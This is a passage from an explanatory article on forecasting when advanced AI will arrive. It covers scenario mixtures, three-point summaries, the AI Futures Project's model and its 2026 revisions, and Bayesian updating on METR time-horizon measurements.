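5. For each date, multiply each scenario's chance of arrival by its weight and add up the results.
6. Read off the dates by which arrival is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and ask whether they are believable.

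Suppose the trend date is about four years away. The forecaster uses a lognormal curve for each scenario, which rules out past dates and has a long tail of late ones. The median is 2 years for the fast curve, 4 for the trend curve and 12 for the slow curve. The width, σ, is 0.5 for the fast and trend curves. It is 1 for the slow curve because a slowdown could last for very different lengths of time.

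| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.1 years | 2 years | 3.8 years | 97% | over 99% |
| Trend | 2.1 years | 4 years | 7.6 years | 67% | 97% |
| Slow | 3.3 years | 12 years | 43 years | 19% | 43% |
| Mixture, equal weights | 1.5 years | 3.8 years | 20 years | 61% | 80% |
| Mixture, 20% fast, 30% trend, 50% slow | 1.7 years | 5.1 years | 28 years | 49% | 70% |

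With equal weights, the chance of arrival within five years is the average of 97%, 67% and 19%, which is 61%. With the second set of weights, it is 0.2 × 97% + 0.3 × 67% + 0.5 × 19%, or 49%.

A mixture averages probabilities, and averaging the dates instead gives a different and usually later answer. The three medians average 6 years, but the equal-weight mixture reaches 50% after 3.8 years. Moving the slow curve's median from 12 years to 40 would add more than nine years to the average of the medians but only a few months to the mixture's median.

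The scenarios in this example describe the pace of progress, and their curves overlap. Even if progress is on trend, there is a 33% chance that AI takes more than five years to arrive. If the trend window runs from three to five years from now, the equal-weight mixture puts 39% of the probability before the window, 22% inside it and 39% after it, so equal weights on the three paces do not give equal weights on the three date ranges. A forecaster who wants exactly a third in each range can cut each curve off at the edges of its range and scale up what is left. The chance of arrival by the end of the window is then two-thirds, as in Alexander's February split.

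The last step is to check the combined forecast for signs of mistakes in the earlier steps. A forecaster with the equal-weight mixture should be as willing to bet on arrival before 3.8 years as after. If the 90% date of 20 years seems too early, the slow scenario needs changing, because the other two put almost all their probability before then. Adding a 5% chance of "never" would move the 90% date to 33 years, but the median only from 3.8 years to 4.1.

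### Three dates in place of a curve

Sometimes a forecaster needs to reduce a whole curve to three dates, for example to use it in a budget. The standard shortcut is to use the dates by which arrival is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, weighted 30%, 40% and 30%. Oil geologists call this Swanson's rule and use it to estimate the average size of a field.

The three dates on the trend curve above are 2.1, 4 and 7.6 years away, with a weighted average of 4.5 years. A research programme that costs $2 million a year until AGI arrives would therefore have an expected cost of about $9 million. The exact average of the curve is 4.53 years, so using only the three dates barely changes the estimate.

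The weights come from the bell curve, where the 10% and 90% dates each lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle. If each outer date has a weight of *w*, then:

standard deviation of the three points = 1.28 × σ × √(2*w*)

Giving each of the two outer dates a weight of 30% produces a spread of 0.99σ, which is almost right. Equal thirds produce a spread of 1.05σ, which makes the forecast about 5% too wide. This is because they put 67% of the weight on the outer dates, when 60% would be enough.

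The same is true of a lognormal if the forecaster measures spread on the logarithm of the wait. When spread is measured in years, however, both sets of weights miss much of a long tail. For a lognormal with a median of 4 years and σ of 1, the true standard deviation is 8.6 years, but the standard weights give 5.5 and equal thirds give 5.7. A forecaster whose slow scenario stretches over decades therefore needs more than three points.

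An error of 5% does little harm, but treating the three dates as equally likely scenarios can cause a much larger one. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published Kokotajlo's dates for an Automated Coder: 10% likely by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Someone who labelled these fast, trend and slow and gave each a one-third probability would report a 33% chance of arrival by January 2027, more than three times Kokotajlo's 10%. Giving the 10% date the standard weight of 30% doesn't imply a 30% chance of arrival by then either, because that date represents the whole early part of the curve.

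### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model is the fullest published example of a forecast that combines many possible paths. Each forecaster chooses a probability distribution for every uncertain input, such as how fast the time horizon is doubling now, rather than dividing probability between slow, on-trend and fast scenarios. Each run of the model draws a value for every input and simulates progress from those values. The probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it does.

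When a simulation draws each input from a probability distribution, a run in which several inputs take values that imply slow progress is a slow scenario, so the forecaster never has to decide where "slow" begins. The simulation also handles interactions, such as AI speeding up research while growth in computing power falls. But the forecaster still has to choose every distribution, and a mistake in one of them is harder to notice than a mistaken weight of 80% on "slow".

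The hardest input to estimate is the amount of effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The first version of the model derived it from METR's time horizons, but the forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon was enough. Kokotajlo's median requirement at the end of 2025 was a horizon of 3 years at 80% success. Lifland's was about 125 years, according to a reader's comment that the AI Futures Project answered. The difference is 5.4 doublings, which would take two and a half years if the pace stays steady at their estimate of 5.5 months per doubling.

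In August the group added two other ways to set the requirement. One extends the growth in how much AI speeds up software engineers. A speed-up of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters subtract one and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates 2x now and 20x required, which leaves 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of 5 months per doubling, they would take 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

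The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Staff surveys at Anthropic showed the speed-up rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months to correct for one unusually strong model, which would put the arrival of an Automated Coder in November 2027. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. His lower bound for the present speed-up was 1.04x, the bottom of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. With that starting value, the same formula gives spring 2030.

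The other addition extrapolates revenue. The leading company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed what that revenue would be when a leading company first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also rises when a company devotes more of its chips to serving customers, which is little evidence of how capable its AI is. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year.

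Each forecaster then weighted the three methods, and the model mixed the results. The speed-up got the most weight, mainly because the forecasters had a clearer idea of how large it must be for an Automated Coder. The weights hardly mattered for Kokotajlo because the methods gave him almost the same date. His mixture was therefore about as narrow as each method's forecast, whereas disagreement would have made it wider than any of them. However, all three methods feed the same simulation, so an error in how it treats computing power or automated research would affect every method without showing up in the spread.

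### When forecasters override the model

None of the three forecasters simply published the model's output. Halstead thought his version was too confident, so he lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

He gave reasons for both an earlier and a later date. Early results from another research group suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts at choosing promising research ideas on tasks with checkable answers, which favoured an earlier date. So did investment, because the forecasting model's figures dated from December and he had since come to expect more spending. The date might be later if AI's unreliable judgment and imperfect alignment improved more slowly than its technical skill and limited its usefulness. He also allowed for errors that nobody had thought of.

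An override like this is also a mixture, with an extra scenario in which the model is wrong. Halstead didn't describe it that way, but his figures fit a weight of 75% on the model and 25% on an alternative that gives a 30% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. Writing the override as a scenario lets other people question whether a 25% chance of serious model error is reasonable.

Lifland also moved his dates later to account for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data, which the model ignores. He adjusted less than he had for the group's previous model because he thought the new one was better tested. Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed, and he moved his date one month earlier because progress was running at about 75% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*.

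| August 2026 forecast of an Automated Coder | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other but the late ones are 40 years apart, so the forecasters disagree mostly about how likely a long delay is and how long it could last. Someone with no reason to prefer one forecast could average the three forecasters' probabilities, which gives about a 66% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030.

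### How evidence changes the weights

After a year of results, a forecaster can revise the scenario weights with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by how likely the evidence was under that scenario. Suppose the time horizon doubles an average of 1.5 times a year if progress is slow, 2.5 times if it is on trend and 3.5 times if it is fast. Actual results scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the scatter follows a bell curve:

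new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−(observed − expected)² ÷ (2 × 0.7²))

The forecaster then scales the new weights so that they sum to one. Here are the results if the horizon doubles three times in the year, with some rounding:

| Scenario | Expected doublings | Multiply weight by | New weight, from equal thirds | New weight, from 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3.5 | 0.77 | 47% | 35% |
| Trend | 2.5 | 0.77 | 47% | 53% |
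| Slow | 1.5 | 0.10 | 6% | 11% |

Three doublings are halfway between what the trend and fast scenarios predict, so the result favors neither. It is strong evidence against slow progress, though. Even the forecaster who began with half the probability on the slow scenario ends up with only 11% on it.

The example is close to what happened. The longest time horizon METR measured grew from 5.3 hours in November 2025 to roughly 40 hours a year later, or 2.9 doublings. But the scatter may be larger than 0.7 doublings. METR's confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.5 doublings for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.9 for Opus 4.6, and the change between two measurements with those errors has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Using 1.1 in the formula gives slow progress a probability of 18% instead of 6%. Noisier measurements should move a forecast less, and METR's have become noisier as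 horizons have grown.

### Slow from now and slow later

A more serious flaw is that the update assumes slow progress would already have shown up in the data. Fast progress in 2026 can't make a shortage of chips or money in 2029 any less likely.

To deal with this, the forecaster can split the slow scenario into "slow from now" and "slow later". Suppose each starts with half of the slow scenario's one-third probability, and "slow later" follows the trend until 2029.

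| Scenario | Weight before | Weight after three doublings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 33% | 39% |
| Trend | 33% | 39% |
| Slow from now | 17% | 3% |
| Slow later | 17% | 19% |

Slow progress keeps 22% in total, compared with 6% when there was only one slow scenario. The probability of "slow later" rises a little because it takes a share of what "slow from now" lost. The trend scenario is still twice as likely as "slow later", and good results in 2027 and 2028 would not change that. Before 2029, only evidence about the causes of a slowdown, such as chip orders or plans for power stations, can change that ratio.

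The mistake would carry over into the combined forecast. With the three lognormals from the start of the section, cutting the probability of slow progress from a third to 6% raises the chance of arrival within five years from 61% to 78%. With a 22% probability of slow progress, the chance is 68%. The slow curve's median of 12 years only makes sense if the curve includes later slowdowns and stalls, since even at 1.5 doublings a year, the worked example's 8.4 doublings would take less than six years.

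The two slow scenarios also need separate curves, because a late slowdown matters little if AI has nearly reached the threshold by then. If the horizon doubled 2.5 times a year until the start of 2029 and half as often after that, it would reach a working year only five months later than it would have without the slowdown. So a forecaster with a low threshold can think a slowdown in 2029 is very likely and still expect AGI early.

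### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions since the end of 2025, so readers can see how one group changed its mind and why. Until August, the medians below are for an Automated Coder. In November the group switched to a harder milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

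| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

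The group began the year by moving its forecast later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the new model in December and reported that it put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

In April, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier because time horizons had grown faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the required horizon from three years to one, which moves his date about six months earlier at a four-month doubling time. The group also gave a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies were still predicting that research would soon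 be automated, when they could have backed down.

The August revision was smaller, and the dates before and after it are not quite comparable. Until then, only some of the forecasters had allowed for deliberate slowdowns. From August, they all assumed AI would develop as fast as was technically possible.

The November revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations alongside the full model, including one of AI's "research taste", its ability to pick ideas worth pursuing.

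| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in staff's reported productivity gains | mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

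Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate sources would be. They also differ in what they cover. The simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automated research, and the staff's reports are probably exaggerated.

The last method applies Bayes' rule to a simulation. The forecasters kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate and looked at when the milestone arrived in them. Most of these runs started with AI whose research taste already equalled a typical researcher's. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later because the acceleration between May and November was gentler.

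Filtering like this works well when the evidence is unsurprising. Here, fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's inputs had a speed-up that large, so the filtered forecast depends on the model's most extreme runs. Such a surprise is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of seeing this speed-up if it was. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should put the chance that the model is badly wrong at about 45%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion about what it was.

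The filter also treats 1.7 as an exact observation, although METR's own range was wide. A better filter would also keep slower runs but give them less weight. That would probably move the forecast later than February 2027 and widen it.

How far METR's report should move an outsider's forecast depends on how much they trust the evidence Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

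A forecaster can allow for the chance that METR's analysis is misleading without ignoring the report. Suppose a sound analysis had a 50% chance of producing these findings if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it isn't, which favours fast progress by 5 to 1. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance the analysis is misleading, in which case these findings were 30% likely whether or not progress is fast. The evidence then favours fast progress by only 2.3 to 1. A forecaster who started with a one-third weight on fast progress would raise it to 54% instead of 71%.

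In Mowshowitz's view, many people were correcting their earlier failure to update. The companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he asks what people expected METR to find when it looked. His complaint is sound in principle, because forecasters who can guess which way their next revision will go should make it now. The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier in April, August and November, but three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that the group reacted too slowly. The reversal on research speed-ups is stronger evidence, because the group had lowered that estimate in December and it turned out to be the model's main error.

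Because the forecasts now assume no deliberate slowdown, the group can add one as a separate input and run the model again. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, did this for Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help to build its successors. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own trial wait of 14 days, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These delays are much smaller than the forecasters' revisions during 2026, which moved their medians by years.

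### Why a forecast can get later as time passes

The 2026 revisions moved dates earlier because progress was faster than expected. If AGI doesn't arrive, the dates must move later. Each year without it rules out the earliest remaining part of the curve and reduces the weight on scenarios in which it arrives early. The table starts from the equal-weight mixture and assumes that the forecaster learns only that AGI hasn't arrived.

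| Years without AGI | Fast | Trend | Slow | Median date, from the start | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 21% | 39% | 40% | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 3% | 28% | 69% | 10.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 | under 1% | 6% | 94% | 20 years | 10 years |

After two years the median date is a year later, though the remaining wait is shorter. After five years the remaining wait is longer than it was at the start, because the forecaster has mostly given up on the fast and trend scenarios, and the slow one always implied a long wait. The 80% interval also widens, from about 19 years at the start to 34 after five years. The AI Futures Project, however, expects its own uncertainty to shrink on average as data come in.

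As time passes without AGI, an honest forecaster's date has to move later if nothing else changes, though critics often treat this as a sign of bad faith. The forecaster in the table starts by giving AGI a 21% chance of arriving within two years, and that possibility balances the later dates they will have to give if it doesn't. But a forecaster who always says "four years from now" is ignoring the evidence, unless the chance of arrival really is the same every year.

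Forecasters can observe the pace of progress as well as whether AGI has arrived. Two years of fast progress without AGI could leave the median date unchanged or bring it forward, because the measured pace would raise the probability of the fast scenario while the missed dates would lower it. If the measure reached the threshold and AGI still didn't exist, the forecaster would have to question the threshold, since changing the weights on the three scenarios would not correct it.

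In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects people to declare the forecasters discredited if 2027 ends without a transformation. He points out that events should come later than a well-calibrated median half the time. He thinks the forecasters should then lose some credibility, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure of Clinton.

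An outcome favours one forecaster over another by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose one forecaster gave a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 10%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the result favours the second forecaster by 1.8 to 1, because the second gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first gave it 50%. If it does arrive, the result favours the first by 5 to 1.
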